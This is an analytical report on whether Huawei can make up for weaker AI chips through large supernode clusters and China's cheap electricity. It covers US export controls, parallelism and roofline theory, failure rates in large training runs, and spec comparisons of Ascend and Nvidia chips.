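# Whether China can offset weaker AI chips with larger clusters and cheap electricity

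## The question and the parts of an AI cluster

AI models run on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The United States restricts the sale of these chips to China, along with the machinery and components that Chinese firms would need to make equivalents. Huawei, a telecommunications company and China's largest designer of AI chips, has responded by joining hundreds or thousands of weaker chips into single large systems. This approach tends to use more electricity for the same work, but China has ample electricity and builds quickly.

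How well large clusters can make up for weak chips matters for American export policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip than any it had approved for export there before. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it did so partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. Relaxing the controls gives away an advantage unless large clusters of weak chips do nearly the same job as clusters of stronger ones, in which case the controls reduce American firms' sales and achieve little.

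### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Each stack consists of layers of ordinary memory silicon, connected to the logic by thousands of very short wires. The dies and memory sit on a wiring layer called the interposer, and the whole assembly is called the package. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, a single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers place several side by side to fit more computing power in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM per package.

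A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Newer nodes fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Yield is the share of manufactured dies or packages that work. One flaw can ruin a die, so yield falls as dies get larger. A manufacturer that makes up for an old process with larger dies therefore discards a larger share of them.

Two speeds describe the finished chip. The first is its peak arithmetic speed, the number of operations it can perform per second, in FLOP/s. This figure means little without the number format, because the same chip can perform more operations per second in shorter formats. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) rates the Ascend 950, part of Huawei's Ascend line of accelerators, at 1 PFLOP/s (a thousand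 trillion operations per second) in FP8 and 2 PFLOP/s in FP4. The second speed is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, in terabytes per second.

### From one chip to a cluster

A large model needs many accelerators at once. The fastest network in a system joins a limited group of them, called the scale-up domain, so that they exchange data quickly enough for software to use them almost as one device. A slower scale-out network connects these domains. In Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, Epoch AI puts each chip's bandwidth at 900 gigabytes per second inside the rack and 100 outside it, a ninefold drop. In the Chinese transcript by 母 (2026), *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, Xu quotes 1.8 and 0.2 terabytes per second for Nvidia's rack, which is the same ratio, apparently counting traffic in both directions.

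Huawei extends the fast network much further. Its supernode, sold as a SuperPoD, is a scale-up domain of hundreds or thousands of chips spread over many racks. The first joins 384 chips, and Huawei's cloud business offers it as the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of that generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Other Chinese companies have adopted the idea. Almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

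The chips sit in a building with cooling equipment, transformers and a grid connection that can carry only a limited amount of power. This limit applies in China too. At a press roundtable summarised by Huawei (2026), Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, gave the power system of a single campus as one of two reasons for planning training clusters of roughly 200,000 chips. Liao called the number relatively conservative.

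### Training, prefill and decode

Training creates the model. The chips process a batch of text, measure the model's errors, adjust its parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and repeat this with the next batch, for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results at every step, so a slow link or a failed chip delays the rest. Epoch AI notes that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale their arithmetic units are idle part of the time, waiting for data.

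Running a trained model is called inference, and for a language model it has two stages. In the first, prefill, the system reads the prompt. It can process many tokens (words or parts of words) together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token it has to read the model's parameters from memory again, along with stored data about the conversation so far, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

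Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes of parameters and must read all of them for each token. At 4 terabytes per second it can read them 40 times a second, so no single user gets more than about 40 tokens per second, however fast the chip's peak arithmetic is. At 1.6 terabytes per second the ceiling is 16. Two versions of the Ascend 950 have these bandwidths and share the same compute die. In the keynote, Xu assigned the slower-memory 950PR to prefill and recommendation systems, and the faster 950DT to decode and training. Operators can ease the bandwidth limit by serving many users with each reading of the parameters, or by spreading the model over more chips, which is one of the attractions of a supernode.

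### Usable compute

Most of the dispute over the Chinese strategy fits into one identity:

usable compute = number of chips × peak arithmetic per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that a real workload achieves. In training, engineers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model itself requires and excludes work repeated to save memory. The number of chips in the identity, multiplied by the power each one draws (including its share of networking and cooling), cannot exceed the power available.

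Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950DT can do roughly half as much FP8 arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Suppose one operator runs 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and a competitor runs 950DTs at only 30 per cent. The competitor needs about 2,700 chips to do the same amount of computing. If each draws as much power as an H100 and both operators pay the same price for electricity, the competitor's electricity bill is also about 2.7 times as high.

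The Chinese response works on every part of this:

- To raise the number of chips, China is expanding its own factories, and Huawei has used up stocks of foreign parts and designed around scarce ones. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR has slower memory because Huawei could not get enough HBM.
- To raise the peak per chip, Huawei is adding support for shorter number formats and plans to put more silicon in each package. It also plans to stack logic dies vertically, though Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip of that kind before 2030.
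- To raise utilisation, it builds supernodes, develops its own programming software (CANN) and uses one communication protocol, UnifiedBus, both inside and between supernodes. Liao said at the roundtable that data cross from one network to the other in about 150 nanoseconds, where a change of protocol takes microseconds.
- To relax the power constraint, China has its generating capacity, its grid and its speed of construction.

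A supernode has no more peak arithmetic than the chips inside it. It can help those chips spend less time waiting and can hold a model too large for a smaller group, but someone still has to manufacture each chip. Spare electricity doesn't produce chips either, but it lets a country run every chip it obtains, however inefficient. A country short of power has to care about performance per watt, the arithmetic or tokens it gets for each unit of electrical power. Spare power also affects the total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying, housing, powering and running a system over its working life.

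### How the export controls created the problem

The United States restricted each input in turn. In 2020 US sanctions barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei (Caixin Global, 2025). In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. Nvidia sold Chinese customers reduced versions instead, and in October 2023 the government stopped shipments of those too, including the A800 and H800, according to the South China Morning Post. American rules also prohibit Chinese firms in general from having advanced AI chips made in overseas factories, which leaves them dependent on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuits on silicon. Blablová and Rahman (2025) write in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that these machines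 come almost exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. The equipment controls began under the first Trump administration and widened under Biden, and Epoch AI expects them to hold SMIC to the equivalent of 5 nm at best until the end of the decade. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024, after Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. The controls have not been fully effective. McGuire estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. American policy on finished chips has also gone back and forth. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a reduced chip for the Chinese market, but in July Nvidia announced that it would get them, five months before the H200 decision.

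### The claim and the denial

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in June 2025 that Huawei uses "cluster computing to compensate for single chips" (translated in Schneider 2025, *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*). He conceded that Huawei's single chips are a generation behind American ones, but later claimed that "with stacking and clustering, our computing outcomes match the state of the art". Schneider notes the apparent contradiction, but both statements can be true if the concession is about chips and the later claim is about systems. The dispute is over whether systems built from weaker chips can match the best. Ren also named ample electricity as one of the things AI depends on, and called China's power generation and grids excellent.

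Xu has made the argument more as a matter of necessity. In the 2025 keynote, Xu said that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time, and that Huawei had chosen to concentrate on "combining chips" because it lacked access to advanced nodes. At the company's conference in September 2026, Xu presented an architecture meant to let a million processors work as one computer. The largest cluster Huawei was then deploying and testing had 256,000. Xu told the roundtable that Huawei's chips may be less advanced but that "at least their supply is assured". But Xu also said that Huawei could not meet demand even within China, and that how much Chinese models were trained on Ascend would depend on how many chips it could supply.

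The strongest statement about electricity comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a competitor of Huawei. Fortune (2025) reported him saying in late 2025 that China has twice as much energy as the United States, and that an American data center takes about three years from groundbreaking to a working AI supercomputer while China can "build a hospital in a weekend". In April 2026 he went further, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is a parallel problem, that China has plenty of chips and empty data centers, and that with abundant energy it can "gang up more chips even if they're seven nanometer", according to notes on the interview in *YouTube Research* (2026). Huang wants permission to sell in China, and a strong Huawei helps his case. Schneider points out that Huawei and the Chinese government have the opposite incentive, to understate what they can make so that Washington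 sees less need to tighten the controls on equipment.

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, grants that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, but argues that Huawei "simply cannot make enough chips" to make up for their lower quality and is falling further behind in both quantity and quality. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It finds Huawei most competitive in large systems and networking, and thinks good engineering could narrow the gap in realised performance. But it has not seen enough results from production workloads to conclude that clustering fully offsets the chips' weakness.

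Hardly anyone in this debate disputes China's advantage in electricity. Huang and McGuire disagree about how many chips China has. Huawei and Epoch AI disagree mainly about what a very large supernode achieves in practice.

### Three meanings of "offset"

People who argue about whether China can offset weaker chips often have different tests in mind, and the answer could depend on the test.

The narrowest test is whether a Chinese developer can train one frontier model. This takes many chips in one place, good utilisation and few failures, but only part of the national supply. Blablová and Rahman doubt that China will overtake the West in compute, but they think Chinese developers can train frontier models on weaker chips at a considerably higher cost. They worry partly that the domestic supply is spread across dozens of developers. Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to attempt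 models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. If each wanted a cluster of 256,000 chips, together they would need between 1.5 and 1.8 million, at least as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 across all types.

A company serving many users can spread their requests over many data centers, because the requests are largely independent, and does not need one enormous machine. The total supply of chips, the cost per token and, for decode, memory bandwidth are what matter. Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic. Epoch AI projects that, with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's by bandwidth and 1 per cent by arithmetic.

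Matching the total computing capacity of the United States is by far the hardest of the three tests. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. The measure ignores memory, networks and software, so it misses any gain a supernode makes through better utilisation. That gain is limited, because a cluster already running at 30 per cent of its peak could at most roughly triple its output. Xu does not claim parity on this test. When asked in September 2026 about American calls to slow AI development, Xu said that the main American model developers have more computing power than the Chinese ones.

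## What theory says about replacing strong chips with many weak ones

If an operator replaces each strong chip with k chips that are each 1/k as fast, total peak arithmetic speed stays the same. Each calculation takes as long as before, because each weak chip does 1/k of the work. But the chips have to exchange more data in total, messages take just as long to arrive, and k times as many chips can fail. How much this slows the work depends on the workload and how the operator divides it.

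### Four ways to split a job

A language model is a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer consists mostly of large tables of parameters, which the chips multiply by the intermediate values (activations) of each token. In training, the chips also compute gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Operators can divide this work among chips in four ways, and usually combine several for large models.

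| Kind of parallelism | What each chip holds | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model, for its share of the batch | Gradients for every parameter | Once per training step |
| Tensor | A slice of every table | Partial results for every token | Several times in each layer |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Activations for every token | Whenever a token moves on to the next chip's layers |
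| Expert | Some of the experts | Activations for every token | To the chosen experts and back, in each expert layer |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, derive how much data each kind of parallelism moves between chips. With data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter at every step, however small its share of the batch. For a model with 100 billion parameters in BF16, that is about 400 gigabytes. The chips can send much of this while they are still calculating. Tensor parallelism allows less of this overlap, because the next calculation can't start until the partial results have arrived.

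Pipeline parallelism sends little data between chips, but chips holding later layers sit idle until the first tokens reach them. With 16 groups of layers and a batch cut into 64 pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19 per cent. Newer schedules can remove this idle time if the batch has enough pieces.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so simple data parallelism, otherwise the easy choice, won't work for them. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that training with the common Adam method takes about ten bytes per parameter, so a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory has room for about 9 billion parameters. Operators can spread the stored parameters over many chips and fetch each layer just before using it, which creates about as much traffic between chips as simple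 data parallelism. For the largest models, they also need the other kinds of parallelism.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Huawei's first supernode, explains that ordinary networks between machines can handle data and pipeline parallelism, but tensor and expert parallelism need frequent small messages with little delay. Many operators therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism within a single machine. A supernode makes both practical across more chips.

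### The roofline model

A chip can run short of arithmetic or short of data. The roofline model puts this in one line:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a workload does for each byte it reads from memory. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth gives a threshold in the same unit. Below this threshold, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed and some of its arithmetic units sit idle. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* puts the threshold at about 298 operations per byte for an H100 in BF16.

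The Ascend 950DT has 2 PFLOP/s of FP4 compute and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so its crossover is at 500 operations per byte. Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI puts at 13.5 PFLOP/s and 8 terabytes per second, has its crossover near 1,690. The B300 has more compute and more bandwidth, but the Ascend has more bandwidth per unit of compute.

In decode, the chip does two operations with each parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce each user's next token. An FP4 parameter occupies half a byte, so serving one user takes four operations per byte. The figure is lower in longer formats, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it at one to two. If the chip serves 32 users each time it reads the parameters, the operations per byte rise 32-fold. In prefill, the chip uses each parameter for every token of the prompt, so a 2,000-token prompt allows up to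 8,000 operations per byte in FP4. The table applies the formula to these cases, counting only the reading of parameters.

| Workload | Operations per byte | 950PR (TFLOP/s) | 950DT (TFLOP/s) | B300 (TFLOP/s) | B300 ÷ 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user | 4 | 6.4 | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| Decode, 32 users | 128 | 205 | 512 | 1,024 | 2 |
| Decode, 512 users | 2,048 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 |
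| Prefill, 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 |

Two 950DTs can match a B300 at decode for small and medium batches, although matching its arithmetic throughput would take nearly seven. Arithmetic becomes the limit for the 950DT at about 125 users and for the B300 at about 420, and between those points the B300's lead per chip grows from a factor of 2 to 6.75. The figures also support Huawei's choice of the 950PR for prefill, where it performs as well as the 950DT.

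Operators find it hard to reach batches large enough to bring out Nvidia's full advantage, because each conversation adds its own stored data, known as the KV cache. For Meta's Llama 2 13B, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates 6.7 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens, against 26 gigabytes of parameters, so the caches of four such conversations take up more memory than the model itself. In BF16, the chip does only about one operation per byte of cache it reads, and adding users doesn't raise that ratio, since each brings another cache. *SPAD* (2025) notes that arithmetic can become the limit on decode in large batches, but that this may be rare because of cache sizes and the need to answer quickly.

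Chips with high bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed lose some of their advantage when running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models use a form of attention (the part of a model that draws on earlier tokens) that compresses the cache but, in DeepSeek-V3, needs about four times as much arithmetic to read it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) finds that arithmetic tends to limit such models in long conversations.

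### Less work between messages

The roofline argument also applies to the network. With data parallelism, communication doesn't hold up the calculation as long as

tokens per chip > chip's FLOP/s ÷ chip's network bandwidth

How To Scale Your Model puts the threshold for Google's TPU v5p at 2,550 tokens per chip, or 850 if the chip uses all its links for this purpose. At 850 tokens per chip, a batch of 16 million tokens can keep about 18,800 chips busy.

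If an operator replaces each chip with k chips of 1/k the speed, the left side of the inequality falls by a factor of k. The right side falls by the same factor only if each weak chip has as fast a network link as the strong chip had. To break even, the operator therefore has to buy k times as much total network bandwidth. If each link is also 1/k as fast, exchanging gradients takes k times as long.

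Combining several kinds of parallelism reduces the penalty. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis, total traffic then grows only as about the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so seven times as many chips would exchange 1.6 to 1.9 times as much data. If the network was already the bottleneck and its total capacity stayed the same, the cluster would run at 52 to 61 per cent of its former speed. If the network had spare capacity, the loss would be smaller. Huawei has chosen to spend money on the network, and on paper each chip in its newest supernode has about as fast a link as a Blackwell chip has in its rack.

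Larger batches would give each chip more work between messages, but they help only up to a point. The gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and once the sample is large enough, enlarging it hardly improves the estimate. The critical batch size, B_crit, is the size at which returns start to diminish quickly. Going far beyond it is a poor choice for a country short of chips, because the run needs much more computing for a modest reduction in steps. In the formula that *Power Lines* (2025) uses, training with a batch of size B takes 1 + B/B_crit times the minimum amount of data. This is twice the minimum at the critical size and five times the minimum at four times that size, so the run with the larger batch needs 2.5 times as much computing and still takes 62 per cent as many steps.

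At the scale Huawei plans, an operator that spread a batch of 16 million tokens evenly over 256,000 chips would give each chip about 63 tokens. Data parallelism alone can't work at that size on a network like the TPU's, so the operator would have to split much of the work by tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and the tensor and expert methods need fast links.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is the hardest limit to get around. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a message between machines takes about 1 microsecond, and that summing results across the eight GPUs in one machine takes about 10 microseconds. These delays hardly matter in present training runs, where one matrix multiplication on one chip typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. But layers and training steps have to run in order, so their delays add up. Additional chips still give some speedup when bandwidth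 is the limit, but none when latency is.

### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits in a simulation that searches for the best way to split a three-month training run. With H100s in machines of eight, once a run exceeds about 2×10^28 FLOP for ordinary models or 7×10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models, utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. Latency makes runs beyond roughly 10^31 FLOP impossible, however many chips the operator has. At the growth rate they assumed in November 2024, the largest runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in about three years, around the end of 2027.

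In this analysis, the older A100 has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but maintains its utilisation up to 3×10^28 FLOP, slightly further than the H100, because it has more network bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. The final latency limit doesn't depend on the chip's speed. If every H100 in the cluster could communicate at the speed of Nvidia's network inside a machine, utilisation would hold up to 4×10^29 FLOP, 20 times the limit with the H100's actual network. This is the theoretical case for very large scale-up domains, though the simulation assumes full speed between any two chips.

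These thresholds are rough. They depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The latency limit also depends on the square of the training time, so doubling the time quadruples the size of the largest possible run. The main uncertainty is how fast the critical batch size grows. The baseline assumes it rises with the 1/6 power of training compute. With an exponent of 0.33, which DeepSeek reported, the drop in utilisation moves from 2×10^28 to 3×10^33 FLOP.

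Later evidence falls in between. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that, in their fitted law, critical batch size grows as data to the power 0.47. If data grows with the square root of compute, as in the usual recipe for efficient training, critical batch size grows as compute to the power of about 0.24. The baseline is therefore probably too pessimistic, although these models were tiny by frontier standards.

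Chip supply is a tighter limit for China than any of this. An operator would need about 6.3 million Ascend 950DTs to complete 2×10^28 FLOP in three months at 40 per cent utilisation, even in FP8. That is four times as many as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Real clusters can run into problems at far smaller sizes. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that speed up well across a small number of machines, but whose speedup levels off as more are added and whose step times become unstable, for reasons beyond peak bandwidth.

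### Failures

The simulation also leaves out chip failures. If chips fail independently and one failure stops the job, the mean time between interruptions is the mean life of one chip divided by the number of chips. *SPARe* (2026) reports that this 1/N rule has held in practice for jobs on more than 32 GPUs.

Meta reported 2.0×10^-5 failures per GPU-hour when it trained Llama 3, and *Checkmate* (2025) uses this figure for its estimates. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would stop about every three hours. That rate is consistent with *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which counts 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs.

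After a failure, the operator restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and loses the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but take time to save. *SPARe* gives a formula for the best interval between checkpoints. The table uses this formula with Meta's failure rate and assumes that each save pauses training for ten seconds. The time lost includes saving, repeated work and restarts.

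| Chips | Mean time between failures | Time lost, 10-minute restarts | Time lost, 1-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 9% | 5% |
| 32,768 | 1.5 hours | 15% | 7% |
| 114,688 (7 × 16,384) | 26 minutes | 36% | 15% |
| 256,000 | 12 minutes | 56% | 24% |

Matching 16,384 strong chips with chips one-seventh as fast takes more than seven times as many, because a larger cluster loses more time to failures, and adding chips to make up for the lost time causes further failures. It takes about 13 times as many chips if each restart lasts ten minutes, and about eight times as many if each lasts one minute.

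Restart time therefore matters a great deal, and large clusters are hard to restart quickly. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which just setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that one cluster loaded its checkpoints at only 21.5 per cent of the storage system's maximum speed.

The table may still be too pessimistic. Failures aren't fully independent, since some machines fail repeatedly. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that during training on 6,144 H100s, a service that traces each failure to its source and keeps the faulty machine out of the next restart made the time between failures 3.3 times as long. Newer methods can also keep a job running when a chip fails. But the table's failure rate comes from Nvidia hardware. Ascend chips may fail more or less often, and a large supernode has more optical modules and switches that can break.

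Weak chips are therefore least suited to the largest training runs, which need the whole cluster to stay synchronized and face the extra networking, the limit on batch size and the failures all at once. These problems are much smaller for a run on a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of chips.

### Inference: many users or one fast user

Inference avoids most of the problems of scale because requests are largely independent. An operator can add weak chips in separate groups, and a failure stops only one group. Prefill divides easily this way, but it is limited by arithmetic, so matching one B300 takes nearly seven Ascend 950s. Decode for many users needs only about two 950DTs per B300 at moderate batch sizes.

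Mixture-of-experts models are a reason to make the groups large. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so an average expert receives one token in 32. To reach the 125 tokens per expert needed to keep a 950DT's arithmetic units fully in use, the group has to decode for about 4,000 users at once and have enough memory for all their caches.

Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips, known as wide expert parallelism, provides that memory and leaves each chip with fewer parameters to read. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek's R1 model 320 ways, so that each logic die held one expert. The chips exchange frequent but small messages, so Epoch AI thinks the bandwidth of each link matters less here than how fast a chip can send and receive messages. The software still has to handle uneven load, because some experts receive more tokens than others.

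Fast answers for a single user are a different matter. Erdil models the time per token roughly as

time per token = network delay in all layers + parameter bytes ÷ (number of chips × memory bandwidth)

Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, because more chips have to combine their results in every layer. Beyond a certain number, adding chips therefore reduces speed, regardless of budget. For Llama 3 70B in BF16 on H100s, Erdil calculates a maximum of 234 tokens per second, with 26 chips.

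If each chip had half the H100's memory bandwidth, 52 of them would match the total bandwidth of the 26 H100s but, by the same formula, would produce only about 179 tokens per second. The maximum would be 182 tokens per second, with 41 chips, and adding more would reduce the speed. The loss in speed is proportionally much smaller than the difference in bandwidth, but no quantity of chips or electricity can recover it. Doubling the network's delay per message would reduce speed more, cutting the original H100s' maximum to about 155 tokens per second.

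These are upper limits on speed. Raising the speed for each user greatly reduces total throughput well before reaching them, because the operator has to serve fewer users at a time. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the latency limit on Huawei's supernode from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, each chip's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second.

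## Chips and supernodes compared on paper

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more on some specifications than on others. Compared with Rubin, the generation Nvidia began producing in 2026, the Ascend 950DT has half the memory, 18 per cent of the memory bandwidth and 6 per cent of the FP8 throughput. Huawei's largest supernode still has more than six times the FP8 throughput of a Rubin rack, because it contains over a hundred times as many chips. The network between the chips determines how much of that throughput a single job can use, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to work this out.

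### The chips

Peak arithmetic is in PFLOP/s.

| Chip | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 | 1.5 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 180–192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
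| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |

Xu gave FP8 and FP4 rates for the 950 but no BF16 rate, so the table's BF16 figure is assumed to be half the FP8 rate, as on the H100. The 910C has no FP8 hardware and uses INT8, an eight-bit integer format. Its INT8 rate is calculated from the throughput per TFLOP/s that Zuo and colleagues report. Nvidia's figures are its ratings for dense arithmetic. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" rates for many of its chips that are twice as high, but they apply only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. The B200 and B300 ratings are for eight-chip servers, and Nvidia rates the same B200 about a tenth higher in its GB200 racks. For Rubin, the table gives the lower of two FP4 ratings because the higher one, 50 PFLOP/s, is for inference only.

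The 950DT also comes in a 96 GB version with the same memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 are this version. Epoch AI thinks the closest Nvidia product to the 950PR is the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation and server card with the same FP4 rate and bandwidth, rather than a data-center flagship.

### How the gap changes with the measure

The next table shows how many 950DTs it takes to equal one Nvidia chip on each measure.

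| Nvidia chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B200 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2 |
| B300 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Rubin | 8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Nvidia raised the FP4 rate by half between the B200 and the B300 but didn't change the BF16 or FP8 rates. The widely quoted sevenfold gap between the B300 and the 950 therefore applies only to work that can use four-bit numbers. For training in FP8, the B300's rate is 4.5 times the 950's. Rubin widens the gap in both FP4 and FP8, but its BF16 rate rises by less than half as much as the headline FP4 rate.

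Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind at the chip level, but that gap is in arithmetic speed. The 950DT has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100, and is close on both to the H200, which has 141 GB at 4.8 TB/s. The comparison with the H200 has some relevance to policy because Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell that chip to China. A Chinese buyer who chose the 950DT instead would give up half the arithmetic speed but only a sixth of the bandwidth. The 950DT also matches the H100's arithmetic speed on four-bit models, because the H100 has no FP4 hardware and runs them no faster than eight-bit ones.

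These comparisons leave out software, which can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites measurements of Nvidia's GB300 rack in which one inference program produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228, on the same hardware and at the same speed per user. That nearly fivefold difference is larger than the FP8 gap between the B300 and the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to make the real gap wider than the gap on paper.

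### Why the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C

The newer 950 has a third less eight-bit throughput than the 910C and probably about a third less BF16 throughput, mainly because it contains less silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. The 950's dies are probably smaller because smaller dies yield better at SMIC. Total logic area fell by 40 per cent and BF16 throughput by about 36 per cent, so throughput per square millimetre is roughly unchanged.

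Huawei also used some of the remaining area to expand the vector units, which handle the many smaller steps between the big matrix multiplications, and to add hardware for the programming model that Nvidia's CUDA software is built on. The 950 can fetch memory in 128-byte pieces, while earlier Ascends fetched 512 bytes at a time, so it wastes less bandwidth when a program needs scattered data. Its link to other chips is 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

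Whether the Ascend 950 outperforms the 910C depends on the number format. The 950 is a third faster in FP4 than the 910C is in INT8, but in BF16 it would take about 600 950s to replace the 384 910Cs in a CloudMatrix. A later Ascend chip therefore does not necessarily add more compute than an earlier one. Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.79 of an H100 and a 950 as about 0.5.

### The CloudMatrix 384

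Huawei's first supernode, the CloudMatrix 384, makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It has five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72, each a third as fast as a Blackwell (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). Its chips total about 300 PFLOP/s in BF16, compared with about 180 for the Nvidia system. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it fills 16 racks instead of one and draws about four times the power.

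Zuo and colleagues describe the hardware. Each of 48 servers holds eight Ascend 910C chips, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs (general-purpose processors) and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold four servers each, and the other four racks hold only switches. The system has three separate networks:

- The UB network, named after Huawei's UnifiedBus protocol, joins all 384 accelerators and all 192 CPUs. This is the fast one, and it defines the scale-up domain. Each accelerator can send about 0.4 TB/s into it.
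- A scale-out network joins the accelerators to other supernodes. It uses RDMA, a method that lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its CPU. It also carries the stored data of conversations from the chips that do prefill to the chips that do decode.
- An ordinary Ethernet network handles storage, management and traffic with the rest of the data center.

The UB network is non-blocking, which means that all the chips can send at full speed at the same time, to any other chips, as long as no chip is sent more than it can receive. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of these has 16 links leading out of the server, one to each of the 16 switch chips in its own section of the second tier. The seven sections contain 112 switch chips in total, each with 48 ports, one for every server, which makes 5,376 links between the tiers. Together, the links leaving a server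 can carry as much as the chips inside it can send, so no part of the route has less capacity than the rest. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between servers than within one, and that the extra distance adds less than a microsecond of delay.

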